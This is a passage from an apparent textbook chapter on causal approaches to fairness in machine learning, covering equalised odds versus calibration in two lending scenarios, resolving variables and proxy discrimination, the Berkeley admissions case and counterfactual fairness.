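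The last part is the chance of repayment given the score and the group. In Scenario II, it is 1 / (1 + exp(−2r)) for anyone with score r, because repayment depends only on wealth. In Scenario I, Bayes' rule gives the odds of repayment for a person in group a with record x. It multiplies the group's odds of repayment by the ratio of how likely the record is for a repayer to how likely it is for a defaulter:

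exp(2a) × [exp(−(x − 1)²/2) / exp(−(x + 1)²/2)] = exp(2a) × exp(2x) = exp(2(a + x)).

Since the score is r = a + x, the odds are exp(2r), and the chance of repayment is again 1 / (1 + exp(−2r)).

R̃ equals R\* − A in both scenarios, which is (A + X₂) − A = X₂ in Scenario I and X₃ − A in Scenario II. The joint distribution of all four variables is therefore the same in both scenarios.

Both scores are the best of their kind. The chance of repayment rises with R\*, and the group gives no further information about repayment once R\* is known, so the best unconstrained rule is a cutoff on R\*, however the lender weighs the two kinds of mistake. In Scenario I, X₂ has the same distribution in both groups given the outcome, so it satisfies equalised odds and gives both groups the same ROC curve. No rule that uses X₂ and the group can put either group above that curve. Equalised odds requires both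 groups to be at the same point in ROC space, and a single cutoff on X₂ can reach any point on the curve, so no other rule that satisfies equalised odds can do better. The same argument applies in Scenario II, where the lender can calculate the same two scores from wealth and group.

### Decisions at a cutoff of zero

Suppose both kinds of mistake cost the same, so the lender approves everyone with a score above 0. Repayers have an average R\* of 2 in group 1 and 0 in group −1, so the lender approves 97.7% of repayers in group 1 and half of those in group −1. The remaining figures are calculated the same way.

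| | R\*, group 1 | R\*, group −1 | R̃, group 1 | R̃, group −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 0.977 | 0.500 | 0.841 | 0.841 |
| False positive rate | 0.500 | 0.023 | 0.159 | 0.159 |
| Selection rate | 92% | 8% | 76% | 24% |
| Accuracy | 92% | 92% | 84% | 84% |

With R\*, the lender refuses 20 of every 881 repayers in group 1 and 60 of every 119 in group −1. With R̃, it refuses 140 in group 1 and 19 in group −1. Equalised odds therefore lowers accuracy by eight percentage points, and most of the repayers who lose a loan are in group 1.

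The two scores also differ in calibration. An R\* of 0.8 corresponds to an 83% chance of repayment in both groups, so R\* is calibrated within groups. An R̃ of 0 corresponds to an 88% chance in group 1 and a 12% chance in group −1. In both scenarios, calibration favours R\* and equalised odds favours R̃. If R̃ is the fair score in Scenario I and R\* is acceptable in Scenario II, each criterion gives the intuitive answer in one scenario and the wrong one in the other. Combining them does not help, because the combination would also give the same answer in both scenarios.

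With either score, the two groups have the same ROC curve, but with R\* a given point on the curve corresponds to a cutoff two units higher in group 1. Decisions from R\* can therefore satisfy equalised odds with a separate fixed cutoff for each group, without the randomisation that was needed for credit scores.

The two scenarios still produce identical data when the repayment rates are less extreme. If 0.2A replaces A throughout the formulas, 60% of group 1 and 40% of group −1 repay, as in the first lending example. At a cutoff of 0, the most accurate score then has true positive rates of 0.885 and 0.788 and false positive rates of 0.212 and 0.115. Requiring equalised odds lowers accuracy by only about half a percentage point.

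### One rule with two meanings

In Scenario II, approving everyone with R̃ above 0 means that applicants from group 1 need wealth above 1, while applicants from group −1 need only wealth above −1. The lender therefore refuses an applicant from group 1 with wealth 0.8, who has an 83% chance of repaying, and approves an applicant from group −1 with wealth −0.8, who has a 17% chance.

Scenario I has a corresponding pair of applicants, with the same groups, scores, chances of repayment and decisions. But here the refused applicant, from group 1, has a financial record of −0.2, and the approved applicant, from group −1, has a better one of 0.2. The refused applicant's 83% chance of repayment comes from the high repayment rate of group 1, and would be only 40% if the groups repaid equally often. The same decisions look like a penalty for belonging to the richer group in Scenario II, but in Scenario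 I the lender is refusing to give applicants credit for their group.

Hardt and colleagues call the adjustment in Scenario II "predictive affirmative action". They explain that uncertainty makes the most accurate score depend more strongly on the group than the outcome does, and that the adjustment compensates for this. Repayment rates differ by 76 percentage points between the groups. Selection rates differ by 84 points under R\* and by 52 under R̃, so the adjustment removes more than the 8-point excess. Any imperfect rule with equal error rates has a smaller gap in selection rates than in repayment rates.

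Hardt and colleagues defend the shift with the incentive argument described earlier, but that argument is weaker in Scenario II than in general. Once the lender in that scenario knows an applicant's wealth, any remaining uncertainty is due to chance, and no investment in data would reduce it. A real lender would not know whether it was in that position, so an incentive to look for better features might still be useful.

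### What follows from the proof

The outcome, the group and the score have the same joint distribution in both scenarios, so every oblivious test must give the same result for R\* in both, and likewise for R̃. This applies to error rates, calibration, selection rates and any future oblivious measure. A test that rejects the profiling lender's score in Scenario I also rejects the score of the lender in Scenario II that looks only at wealth. More data cannot help because the proof already assumes that the auditor knows the joint distribution exactly.

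Hardt and colleagues' view that the two lenders deserve different verdicts is a moral intuition, which the proof does not establish. Someone who believes that the wealth gap in Scenario II results from past injustice might object to R\* in both scenarios, and so would not see the identical verdicts as a defect. Someone who thinks that a lender may use any accurate information might accept R\* in both.

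The measurements are meaningful despite the proof. In both scenarios, a repayer from group −1 has a 50% chance of approval under R\*, against 98% for a repayer from group 1. This disparity is real whatever caused it, and an auditor can measure it without a causal graph. But the auditor cannot conclude from it alone that the lender uses group membership, or that removing the group from the formula would reduce the gap, because in Scenario II the same disparity arises from a formula that does not contain the group.

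The proof rules out a test that distinguishes the two scenarios without any causal assumptions, but tests that combine data with such assumptions remain possible. In *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025), a causal analysis starts from assumptions that define a family of possible models, and a fairness criterion picks out some of them. The criterion is then a hypothesis that observational data may be able to test. For example, if an auditor knows that wealth is the only feature that could link group and repayment, finding that equally wealthy people repay at different rates in the two groups would refute the graph in Scenario II.

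### Why seeing all the features does not help

Suppose the auditor demands the features as well as the scores, and the lender hands over a table with columns for Y, A, X₁, X₂ and X₃, where X₁ is a copy of A. The auditor finds that X₃ = X₁ + X₂ in every row. In Scenario I, X₂ is the original record, and someone calculated X₃ by adding X₁ as a bonus or penalty for the applicant's group. In Scenario II, X₃ is the original measurement of wealth, and someone calculated X₂ by subtracting X₁. The rows are the same either way, so the auditor cannot tell whether X₂ or X₃ came first without knowing what the columns mean.

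The limit therefore applies to all observational criteria, not only oblivious ones. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues, 2017) proves a theorem to this effect for one kind of causal discrimination.

An experiment could distinguish the scenarios. In Scenario II, giving a person enough money to raise their wealth from −0.8 to 0.8 would increase their chance of repayment from 17% to 83%. In Scenario I, changing X₃ in the lender's files would not affect repayment, because X₃ is only a number calculated from other columns. Changing the financial record X₂ would not affect it either, because the record is a consequence of the outcome.

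Knowing when each event happened might seem to settle the matter too, because a lender has to score applicants before they repay or default. Baer and colleagues make this objection to their own example of the advertiser who looks for programmers by their visits to Stack Exchange, which has the same structure. In a more realistic version, being a programmer is an unobserved trait U that influences both the visits and the outcome that the advertiser records, a click on its job advertisement:

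A → U → X₂ and U → Y.

Holding Y fixed no longer blocks the path from A to X₂, so a score that uses only X₂ violates equalised odds unless clicking and being a programmer coincide. The same problem arises when a driver's carefulness affects both past accidents and future claims. The original Scenario I is therefore a poor model of most lending and insurance.

But the problem of telling profiling from the use of a relevant trait does not depend on that form. It arises for any lender whose score R\* is the true probability of repayment given all the features and the group, including a lender that profiles. In a second possible world, people have a trait, say financial security, with the same distribution in each group as R\* has in the first world. Each person in the second world repays with a probability equal to that trait, and the features are only signs of the trait and the group. Outcomes,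 groups, features and scores then have the same joint distribution in both worlds. The features come before the outcome in both, so their timing cannot distinguish the worlds. In the first, the score may combine a person's record with a bonus for their group, while in the second the same number measures a trait that directly determines the person's chance of repaying.

### The faithfulness objection

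Graphs that imply different independencies should normally leave different traces in the data. When R\* and R̃ are included as variables, the two scenarios have these graphs:

- Scenario I: A → Y → R̃, with arrows from A and R̃ to R\*;
- Scenario II: A → R\* → Y, with arrows from A and R\* to R̃.

An arrow joins A and Y in the first graph but not in the second, so the graphs are not Markov equivalent by Verma and Pearl's criterion. Kilbertus, Hardt and colleagues point out that such graphs can generate the same distribution only if faithfulness fails. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* (2022) reports the usual defence of faithfulness, which is that effects are unlikely to balance out exactly in practice. On that view, an auditor could safely ignore the construction.

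Two independencies in the data show where faithfulness fails.

| Independence in the data | Scenario I | Scenario II |
|---|---|---|
| R̃ ⊥ A given Y | follows from the graph | results from cancellation |
| Y ⊥ A given R\* | results from cancellation | follows from the graph |

In Scenario I, people with an R\* of 0.8 have a record of −0.2 if they are in group 1 and 1.8 if they are in group −1. Membership of group 1 multiplies the odds of repayment by 7.39, and the slightly poor record multiplies them by 0.67, which gives odds of 4.95. For group −1, the factors are 0.135 and 36.6, which also give odds of 4.95. The better record exactly cancels the group's lower repayment rate. In Scenario II, the cancellation is in R̃, where subtracting A offsets the difference in wealth that remains between the groups among people with the same outcome.

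Kilbertus and colleagues reply that such cancellations are not pathological and arise naturally when people design predictors. For example, if each unit of a variable P adds β to a feature X, a developer can remove the influence of P by using X − βP. The developer has chosen the coefficient so that the two effects of P cancel. Baer and colleagues likewise describe exact cancellation as unusual except when someone constructs a variable to achieve it.

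Ordinary training also produces cancellation unintentionally. The independence of Y and A given R\* is calibration within groups, which accurate scores tend to have whatever the causal graph. The original variables are faithful to their graphs (A, Y and X₂ in Scenario I, and A, X₃ and Y in Scenario II), and faithfulness fails only when the designed scores are added.

Equalised odds creates the other cancellation. Baer and colleagues argue that in a lending graph where every useful feature affects repayment, a prediction can satisfy equalised odds only by violating faithfulness, and that the developer must use the group as an input to do this. They derive the best linear prediction of this kind for normally distributed variables. In the earlier income example, where the predictable part of income averages $40,000 in group 0 and $30,000 in group 1, their formula doubles each person's predictable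 income and subtracts the group's average. Someone with a predictable income of $50,000 would get a prediction of $60,000 in group 0 or $70,000 in group 1. Among people who actually earn $50,000, the average prediction would be $50,000 in both groups, as equalised odds requires. If the spread of predictable incomes also differed between the groups, the developer would have to add random noise to one group's predictions.

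An auditor who assumed faithfulness anyway could confidently reach a false conclusion, because the inferred graph would depend on which score the lender disclosed and not on which scenario was true. An auditor given A, Y and R\* would infer that A and Y are connected only through R\*, as in Scenario II, even if the lender was profiling. An auditor given A, Y and R̃ would infer the structure of Scenario I, even if wealth was the real cause of repayment.

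Faithfulness cannot hold for all four variables together. Under faithfulness, an arrow joins two variables only if they stay dependent whichever other variables the auditor holds fixed. But Y becomes independent of A and R̃ when R\* is fixed, and independent of R\* when A and R̃ are fixed. No arrow could then connect Y to any other variable, although Y is correlated with all three. The auditor would learn that faithfulness had failed but not which graph was correct.

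The reply by Kilbertus and colleagues is about predictors and gives no reason to expect cancellation among features that nobody designed. An auditor who knew which columns were original measurements could discard the calculated ones and apply faithfulness to the rest. In Scenario I, this would leave A, Y and X₂, and since group membership comes first in time, the only graph that fits is A → Y → X₂. In Scenario II, the same reasoning gives A → X₃ → Y. The auditor would still have to rule out hidden common causes and rely on faithfulness. Kilbertus (2021), in *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*, counts faithfulness among the causal inference assumptions that are hard to verify or even untestable.

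## Deciding which causal paths count as discrimination

Hardt and colleagues felt that their two lenders should be judged differently, but they did not define the difference. In 2017, Kilbertus and colleagues, including Hardt, proposed a definition that requires a causal graph and a judgement about which paths in it are acceptable. They took the idea from Judea Pearl's discussion of a dispute about graduate admissions.

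### The Berkeley admissions case

For autumn 1973, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted 44% of the 8,442 men who applied for graduate study and 35% of the 4,321 women. Two years later, Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell reported that the women's disadvantage disappeared when they compared applicants to the same department. Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions?*, give these figures for the six largest departments:

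| Department | Admission rate, men | Admission rate, women | Male applicants | Female applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 82% | 825 | 108 |
| B | 63% | 68% | 560 | 25 |
| C | 37% | 34% | 325 | 593 |
| D | 33% | 35% | 417 | 375 |
| E | 28% | 24% | 191 | 393 |
| F | 6% | 7% | 373 | 341 |
| All six | 45% | 30% | 2,691 | 1,835 |

About 51% of the men but only 7% of the women applied to departments A or B, the two easiest to get into. To remove the effect of these choices, Freedman and colleagues averaged the departments' admission rates for each sex, weighting each department by its share of all 4,526 applicants. The averages were 39% for men and 43% for women. Nearly all of this difference comes from department A, and the gaps in the other five almost cancel.

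### When department choice can excuse the gap

In a simple causal graph of this case, sex can affect admission directly and through the choice of department:

sex → admission and sex → department → admission.

Pearl equates discrimination with the direct effect. On that view, the Berkeley figures contain little evidence of discrimination against women. But this conclusion depends on causal and moral assumptions.

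The causal assumption is that no hidden variable affects both department choice and admission. Suppose Californians are more likely to choose engineering and more likely to be admitted to it. If few women choose engineering, those who do may be Californian more often than the men are. Equal admission rates in engineering could then hide a preference for men. Department choice is a collider here, because sex and home state both affect it. The Berkeley data also contain no measure of qualifications. If the women who applied to mostly male departments were better qualified than the men, equal admission rates would suggest discrimination.

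The moral assumption is that the university may fairly let department choice affect a woman's chances. Bickel and colleagues believed that women's upbringing and schooling had steered them towards crowded fields before they applied, so the admissions committees were not at fault. But some departments may have put women off by treating them badly, and then discrimination would affect admissions through department choice. Kilbertus therefore calls counting only direct effects as discrimination "a strong normative statement". A university could also deliberately underfund the fields that women prefer, and a graph of individual applicants has no variable for that policy.

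American courts do not always accept such an excuse. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), an employer required a high school diploma for its better-paid jobs. The path race → diploma → job has the same form as the path through department choice at Berkeley. The Supreme Court ruled against the employer because the requirement disproportionately excluded black workers and the company could not show that the jobs needed it.

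### Resolving variables and unresolved discrimination

Kilbertus and colleagues leave this judgement to the analyst, who labels a variable as resolving if the protected attribute influences it in a way the analyst accepts as non-discriminatory. For example, an employer must not discriminate by country of origin but may reasonably require certain language skills, even though these often depend on where a person comes from.

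A directed path follows the arrows forwards from one variable to another. A prediction shows unresolved discrimination if at least one directed path runs from the protected attribute to the prediction without passing through a resolving variable. Kilbertus and colleagues call this the sceptical viewpoint because it treats every influence of the attribute as a problem unless someone can justify it.

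If department choice is treated as a resolving variable in the Berkeley case, only the direct arrow from sex to admission can be unresolved discrimination. The definition does not depend on how strong a path is or whom it favours, so if the 20-point advantage for women in department A came from a direct arrow, it would count as unresolved discrimination too.

The definition also distinguishes Hardt and colleagues' two scenarios. In Scenario I, the most accurate score, R\*, adds group membership, A, to the financial record, X₂. In Scenario II, R\* is wealth, X₃. Suppose the analyst accepts wealth as a resolving variable. Scenario II then has no unresolved discrimination, because the only path from the group to the score, A → X₃ → R\*, passes through wealth. Scenario I has unresolved discrimination, because the lender adds A to the score directly.

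Whether R\* and the equalised odds score R̃ (X₂ in Scenario I and X₃ − A in Scenario II) show unresolved discrimination depends on the labels. The following table gives the result for each score.

| Resolving variables | R\*, Scenario I | R\*, Scenario II | R̃, Scenario I | R̃, Scenario II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Wealth | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Outcome | yes | yes | no | yes |
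| Wealth and outcome | yes | no | no | yes |

With both labels, the conclusions match the intuition that R̃ is the fair score in Scenario I and R\* is acceptable in Scenario II. R̃ shows unresolved discrimination in Scenario II because the lender subtracts A from each applicant's wealth, even though this subtraction makes the score satisfy equalised odds.

The table does not show which labels are right. Someone who blames the wealth gap on past injustice may refuse to call wealth a resolving variable, so two people can agree on every arrow in the graph and still disagree about whether the lender discriminates.

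An analyst also has to know what a variable means before labelling it. The lender in Scenario I could store A + X₂ in a separate column and use that column as its score. If an analyst mistook the column for wealth and labelled it resolving, the profiling lender would pass.

### Why the data cannot show unresolved discrimination

Agreeing on how to label the variables is not enough either. An analyst may know the joint distribution of the group, the outcome and the features, and have already chosen the resolving variables. Kilbertus and colleagues' Theorem 1 shows that even then, no observational criterion can determine in general whether the best unconstrained predictor or the best predictor that satisfies equalised odds shows unresolved discrimination.

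The proof reuses the two scenarios. Their variables, including the features, have the same joint distribution, so an observational criterion must give the same answer in both. But if wealth is a resolving variable, R\* shows unresolved discrimination in Scenario I and not in Scenario II, so the criterion is wrong in one of them.

For R̃, the proof requires a different choice of resolving variable. If wealth is the only resolving variable, R̃ exhibits unresolved discrimination in both scenarios, so there is no contradiction. If the outcome is resolving, R̃ does so only in Scenario II, and the same argument works. Kilbertus and colleagues do not state this choice explicitly.

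The theorem applies only to auditors who have nothing but data. An auditor who can read the lender's formula and sees that it adds A to the financial record knows that the direct arrow exists.

### Causal relatives of demographic parity and equalised odds

If the analyst labels no variable as resolving, a score avoids unresolved discrimination only if no directed path runs to it from the protected attribute. This condition is a causal analogue of demographic parity. If the analyst labels only the outcome as resolving, every directed path from the attribute to the score must pass through the outcome, which is a causal analogue of equalised odds.

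A score can satisfy the causal version of demographic parity and fail the statistical one. Suppose the region where people grow up influences both their religion and their income, but religion has no effect on income. No directed path then leads from religion to a score based on income, yet the average score differs between religions. Conversely, a lender that sets a separate cutoff for each group to equalise approval rates satisfies the statistical version, but its decisions depend directly on the group.

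A predictor can likewise satisfy equalised odds but not its causal version, or the causal version but not equalised odds. R̃ in Scenario II is an example of the first case. The earlier example of interest rates illustrates the second: a prediction based only on the rate fails equalised odds but satisfies the causal version, because race does not affect the rate a borrower pays.

Kilbertus and colleagues argue that directed paths better express the idea that the protected attribute should not affect the prediction. This is a good reason to prefer them when the question is how a decision maker treats people. But someone who objects to large gaps in lending, whatever their cause, has less reason to prefer them.

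### Proxies and how to remove their influence

Treating every unexplained path as discrimination may rule out nearly all useful features, since race or sex can influence most of a person's life. Kilbertus and colleagues also describe a "benevolent viewpoint", which allows every path except those through a proxy. A proxy is a variable, such as a person's name, that the protected attribute influences and that the analyst believes should not affect the prediction.

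They define proxy discrimination by intervention. A score R shows no proxy discrimination if setting the proxy P to any value from outside leaves the distribution of scores unchanged:

Pr(R | do(P = p)) = Pr(R | do(P = p′)) for all values p and p′.

If the proxy has no effect on the other features, the developer only has to leave it out of the model. Otherwise the features carry its influence into the score. Kilbertus and colleagues show how to cancel this influence when the equations are linear:

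P = αA + N

X = α′A + βP + N′

R = λ_P P + λ_X X.

N and N′ represent unrecorded influences, independent of each other and of A. The developer can choose λ_P and λ_X, the weights on the proxy and the feature. Setting P to p replaces the first equation, and substituting the second into the third gives

R = (λ_P + βλ_X)p + λ_X(α′A + N′).

The value p has no effect on the score if its coefficient is zero, so the developer sets λ_P = −βλ_X. The score is then R = λ_X(X − βP), which is the feature with the proxy's contribution removed. The developer chooses the remaining weight, λ_X, to make the score as accurate as possible.

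For example, suppose that an employer scores applicants by the ratings their past managers gave them. Let P be 1 for people whose names are typical of group 1 and 0 for everyone else, and let

X = 60 − 2A − 5P + N′.

Managers take five points off people with such names, so an employer that hides the names and uses R = X still passes on the penalty. To remove it, the employer has to use the name. The corrected score, R = X + 5P, equals 60 − 2A + N′, which does not depend on the name. The two-point difference between the groups remains because the benevolent viewpoint allows it.

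People with the same rating can get different corrected scores. Of two applicants rated 55, one with a typical group 1 name gets 60 and the other gets 55. Kilbertus and colleagues also define an individual version of proxy discrimination, which compares people with the same features. The corrected score fails the individual version and passes the original, while R = X does the opposite. Among linear scores, only one that uses neither the rating nor the name passes both.

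Removing unresolved discrimination in the same way usually requires the protected attribute. Suppose that a resolving variable E takes the place of the proxy in the linear equations, so that

X = α′A + βE + N′.

The analyst accepts A → E → X → R but not A → X → R. If the score may use only E and X, the developer generally has to drop X, which removes both paths. If the score may also use A, the developer can give A the weight −α′λ_X, which cancels the second path and keeps the first. This brings back the legal risk of using race or sex when making decisions. The original definition, which is based only on paths, would also count the direct arrow from A to the score as discrimination.

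### Where the correction goes wrong

The developer has to know β, the effect of the proxy on the feature. Comparing the average ratings of people with and without the name gives the wrong value, because group membership affects both names and ratings. If the groups are equally large and 80% of group 1 and 20% of group 0 have such names, the average ratings differ by 6.2 points, of which five come from the name and 1.2 from the different mix of groups. An employer that added 6.2 points would give people with the name a 1.2-point advantage.

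In this example, comparing people within the same group gives the correct figure of five. But if family wealth affects both the names parents choose and their children's ratings, that comparison also gives the wrong figure. If managers had ignored names and the five-point gap within groups came entirely from family wealth, the correction would create proxy discrimination.

Hidden common causes can make the effect of an intervention impossible to calculate from the data. Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), in *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, give the example of a system that decides which teachers to fire. The concern is that it penalises teachers whose classes start the year at a low level. Half of the teachers work in low-income areas, where 80% of classes start at a low level, and half in high-income areas, where 20% do. The chances of being fired are:

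| | Low-level class | High-level class |
|---|---|---|
| Low-income area | 1% | 2% |
| High-income area | 25% | 6.75% |

Overall, 5.8% of teachers with low-level classes lose their jobs, and so do 5.8% of those with high-level classes. But if every teacher had a low-level class, 13% would lose their jobs, compared with about 4.4% if every teacher had a high-level class. An auditor who knows each school's area can calculate the 13% and 4.4% figures, but otherwise sees only the two equal rates.

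The correction can also fail if the equations are not linear. Suppose that the name lowers scores by five points in group 0 and eight points in group 1. If the groups are equally large, adding 6.5 points for the name makes the average score the same whether everyone has the name or nobody does. Kilbertus and colleagues call this no proxy discrimination in expectation. But the name would still raise scores by 1.5 points in group 0 and lower them by 1.5 points in group 1. Kilbertus and colleagues also give functions, such as sin(exp(X₁P)), where X₁ is another feature, for which it is unclear how a developer could cancel the proxy's influence at all.

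### Whether race or sex can be a cause

All these definitions treat the protected attribute as a cause of other variables. Some statisticians object that race and sex cannot be causes because no experiment could assign them to people. Pearl and others reply that a cause need not be something we can manipulate. The moon causes tides, for example, although nobody can move it.

Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, makes a different objection. Common methods detect discrimination by measuring how a decision would change if a person's race were different and everything else about them stayed the same. Kohler-Hausmann argues that this model is wrong because discrimination is a "thick ethical concept", which both describes an act and evaluates it. On this view, identifying discrimination requires an account of the social practices that make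 up a racial category and a moral theory of what is fair given those practices.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, apply this objection to causal graphs. Such graphs assume modularity, which means that one can change any mechanism without changing the others. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that many supposed effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social category, so they are not separate from it in the way modularity requires.

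They compare sex with being Catholic. Belief in the resurrection and attendance at Sunday Mass are part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is, rather than separate effects of it. One Catholic can stop going to Mass without changing the religion, but if all Catholics attended a synagogue on Saturdays instead, "Catholic" would no longer mean the same thing. A modular graph would imply that even then the category and its other effects stayed the same.

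In the Berkeley case, they argue that the association between mathematics and men is part of what sex means socially. If men and women applied to study mathematics at equal rates, sex would mean something different, so how a department would treat women in that situation may not show whether it discriminates in the actual one.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also question why the direct effect should matter on its own. An admissions officer who rejected people with attached earlobes would be acting irrationally, and perhaps wrongly, but this would not be discrimination in the same sense as rejecting women, because earlobes, unlike sex, do not affect how people are educated, employed or treated. If the indirect effects of sex make the direct effect discriminatory, an analyst cannot study the direct effect alone.

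Marking more paths as unfair does not fully answer this objection. Methods that keep only the "fair" paths still switch race between white and black at the top of a causal diagram and follow the effects downwards, as an essay in Phenomenal World (2019) points out.

The objection is weaker when the question is only how a formula works. In Scenario I, anyone with access to the lender's formula can change the entry for A and see how the score changes, without needing a theory of race. The objection is more serious for an arrow like the one from group to wealth in Scenario II. To say what that arrow means, an analyst has to explain what it would mean for the same person to have belonged to another group.

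### What experiments with names can and cannot show

Kilbertus and colleagues accept that interventions on race and sex are hard to conceive, which is one reason they define proxy discrimination by intervening on the proxy. For example, researchers can change the name on an application, a proxy for race, and leave the rest alone. Kilbertus and colleagues cite an experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in which applications with typically white names received considerably more interview invitations than those with typically African American names.

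Such experiments avoid the problem of changing a person's race, but they measure only how employers respond to an application, not discrimination that affected the applicant's schooling or earlier jobs.

Researchers also can't be sure what an employer infers from a name. *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2024) cites studies in which typically black names also affected people's beliefs about social class and criminal records. A researcher could add the same information about both to every application so that only race differs. But if those beliefs are part of how people perceive race, this removes some of the effect the researcher set out to measure.

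Making people equal in one respect can make them different in another. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann imagine a prosecutor who reads that two people, one black and one white, were arrested in Brownsville, a low-income and largely black part of Brooklyn. The prosecutor may find the location surprising only for the white arrestee. The same number of previous arrests can also mean different things if the police arrest black people more readily.

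Hu and Kohler-Hausmann use this to reinterpret a 2022 study by Gaebler and colleagues, which found that prosecutors in one jurisdiction charged black and white arrestees at similar rates when their files were similar. Gaebler and colleagues concluded that perceived race had little effect on these decisions. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that equal rates show fair treatment only if prosecutors ought to treat people with the same number of previous arrests alike, even when the police have treated them differently. They want researchers to state and defend the moral assumptions behind such studies, but do not reject the studies themselves.

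A researcher who compares only people with the same number of arrests is treating arrests much like a resolving variable. Kilbertus and colleagues' framework would require the researcher to label arrests as resolving openly, and a critic who believes that the police discriminate could dispute the label.

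## Counterfactual fairness and the causal parts of an error-rate gap

Labelling paths in a graph specifies which influences of a protected attribute count as discrimination, but not how much they affect a given person's prediction. Counterfactual fairness addresses this by requiring each person's prediction to be the same as it would have been if they had belonged to a different group. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues proposed this definition in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017).

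The comparison changes more than the entry for race on an application form. If race affects schooling and schooling affects test scores, the same person in the imagined world may also have a different test score. Write Ŷ(a′) for the prediction a person would have received with the attribute a′. A prediction is counterfactually fair if

Pr(Ŷ(a) = y | X = x, A = a) = Pr(Ŷ(a′) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every prediction y, every alternative group a′, and every combination of features x and group a. Both sides condition on the person's actual features and actual group.

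### Computing a counterfactual

The calculation uses the structural equations behind a causal graph, including their unrecorded background factors U. It has three steps:

1. Infer the person's background factors from their recorded features and group.
2. Set the protected attribute to another value.
3. Recompute everything the attribute affects, with the background factors unchanged.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that scores on a law school entrance exam follow the equation X = 160 − 8A + U. An applicant in group 1 scores 155, so U must be 3. With A set to 0 and U unchanged, the score would be 163. A school that predicted grades from the exam score alone would have predicted a better grade for this applicant in group 0, so its prediction is not counterfactually fair. A prediction based only on U is fair, because U is 3 in both cases. Often the recorded features do not determine U exactly,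 and we can infer only a probability distribution over its possible values. Counterfactual fairness then requires the distribution of predictions for the applicant to be the same under both values of A.

More generally, a prediction is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that the protected attribute does not affect. Background factors meet this condition, so a developer can infer them for each past case and train a model to predict the outcome from them. But inferring them requires knowing the protected attribute. For example, the school can recover U = 3 from a score of 155 only if it knows the applicant's group.

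Deleting the protected attribute from a model's inputs can create unfairness. Kusner and colleagues imagine that aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also prefer red cars but are no more aggressive than other drivers. An insurer that ignores race and charges more for red cars therefore overcharges members of that race. If the relationships are linear, a standard regression on both race and car colour avoids this, because the insurer can infer a driver's aggressiveness from the two together.

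### The law school experiment

Kusner and colleagues tested their method on a survey of 21,790 students at 163 American law schools. They predicted each student's first-year average grade from the entrance exam (LSAT) score and earlier grades (GPA), with race and sex as protected attributes. The error in the table is the root mean squared error, which measures the typical distance between predicted and actual grades.

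| Model | What it uses | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Full | LSAT, GPA, race and sex | 0.873 |
| Unaware | LSAT and GPA | 0.894 |
| Fair Add | the parts of LSAT and GPA that race and sex do not predict | 0.918 |
| Fair K | an inferred trait called "knowledge" | 0.929 |

Fair K assumes that a hidden trait, independent of race and sex, influences all three grades. Fair Add predicts LSAT and GPA from race and sex, then uses only the part of each score that this prediction doesn't explain. Their errors are about 5% to 6% higher than the full model's.

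Kusner and colleagues checked the other two models for fairness by assuming that the causal model behind Fair K was true and using it to generate grades for the same students with a different race or sex. The full model's predictions shifted whenever race changed, and so did the unaware model's, though less. Changing sex made little difference to either, because its estimated effects on LSAT and GPA were very small.

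The experiment shows how much accuracy the method loses on these data and how the ordinary models would behave if the causal model were right. It cannot confirm the causal model, because nobody observed the same student with a different race.

### What the method assumes beyond the graph

Kusner and colleagues describe three levels of assumption. At the weakest level, the developer needs to know only which recorded features the protected attribute does not affect, and uses only those. Kusner and colleagues believed that race and sex had biased every grade in the law school data, which left no such features to use. Fair K relies on the stronger assumption that a hidden trait has a particular relationship to the grades. Fair Add relies on the strongest, a set of equations in which each grade is the sum of an effect of race and sex and an independent personal remainder.

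Agreement on the graph does not settle the equations. Suppose that the graph is A → X, where X is passing a test, and that 60% of group 0 and 40% of group 1 pass. Let each person have a background factor U, spread evenly between 0 and 1. Two sets of equations fit:

- members of group 0 pass if U is below 0.6, and members of group 1 pass if U is below 0.4;
- members of group 0 pass if U is below 0.6, and members of group 1 pass if U is above 0.6.

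A change of group would alter the result for 20% of people under the first set and for everyone under the second. Even an experiment that assigned people to groups at random could not distinguish the two, because nobody takes the test as a member of both groups. Data can sometimes narrow the possible answers, but Kusner and colleagues accept that the equations are in general unfalsifiable. They recommend treating the equations as provisional conjectures, and mention a method for satisfying an approximate version of the criterion under several competing models at once.

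A developer could avoid these assumptions by requiring only that intervening on the attribute leave the average prediction unchanged. Kusner and colleagues reject this because a model could meet this requirement and still discriminate strongly against half the population and strongly in favour of the other half.

They also defend treating race and sex as causes. On their view, an intervention on race is shorthand for many specific changes, each of which may be possible even if nobody could make all of them together. This answers the complaint that no experiment could assign race, but not the objection from Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, who doubt that one can separate the specific changes from race. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) applies a different kind of counterfactual to the same law school data and finds that it can have different implications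 for which model to use.

### Three parts of an error-rate gap

Counterfactual fairness is not defined in terms of error rates, so it cannot explain why a model fails equalised odds. Zhang and Bareinboim addressed this in *Equality of Opportunity in Classification* (2018). They begin with an extreme case in which a defendant's race, prior convictions and a demographic trait always coincide. Three models that each use only one of these variables then have exactly the same gap in false positive rates, although the gap arises differently in each.

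Their causal graph for COMPAS has three kinds of path from race to the prediction:

- a direct path, race → prediction;
- an indirect path, race → prior convictions → prediction;
- spurious paths, which run through variables such as age that race does not affect.

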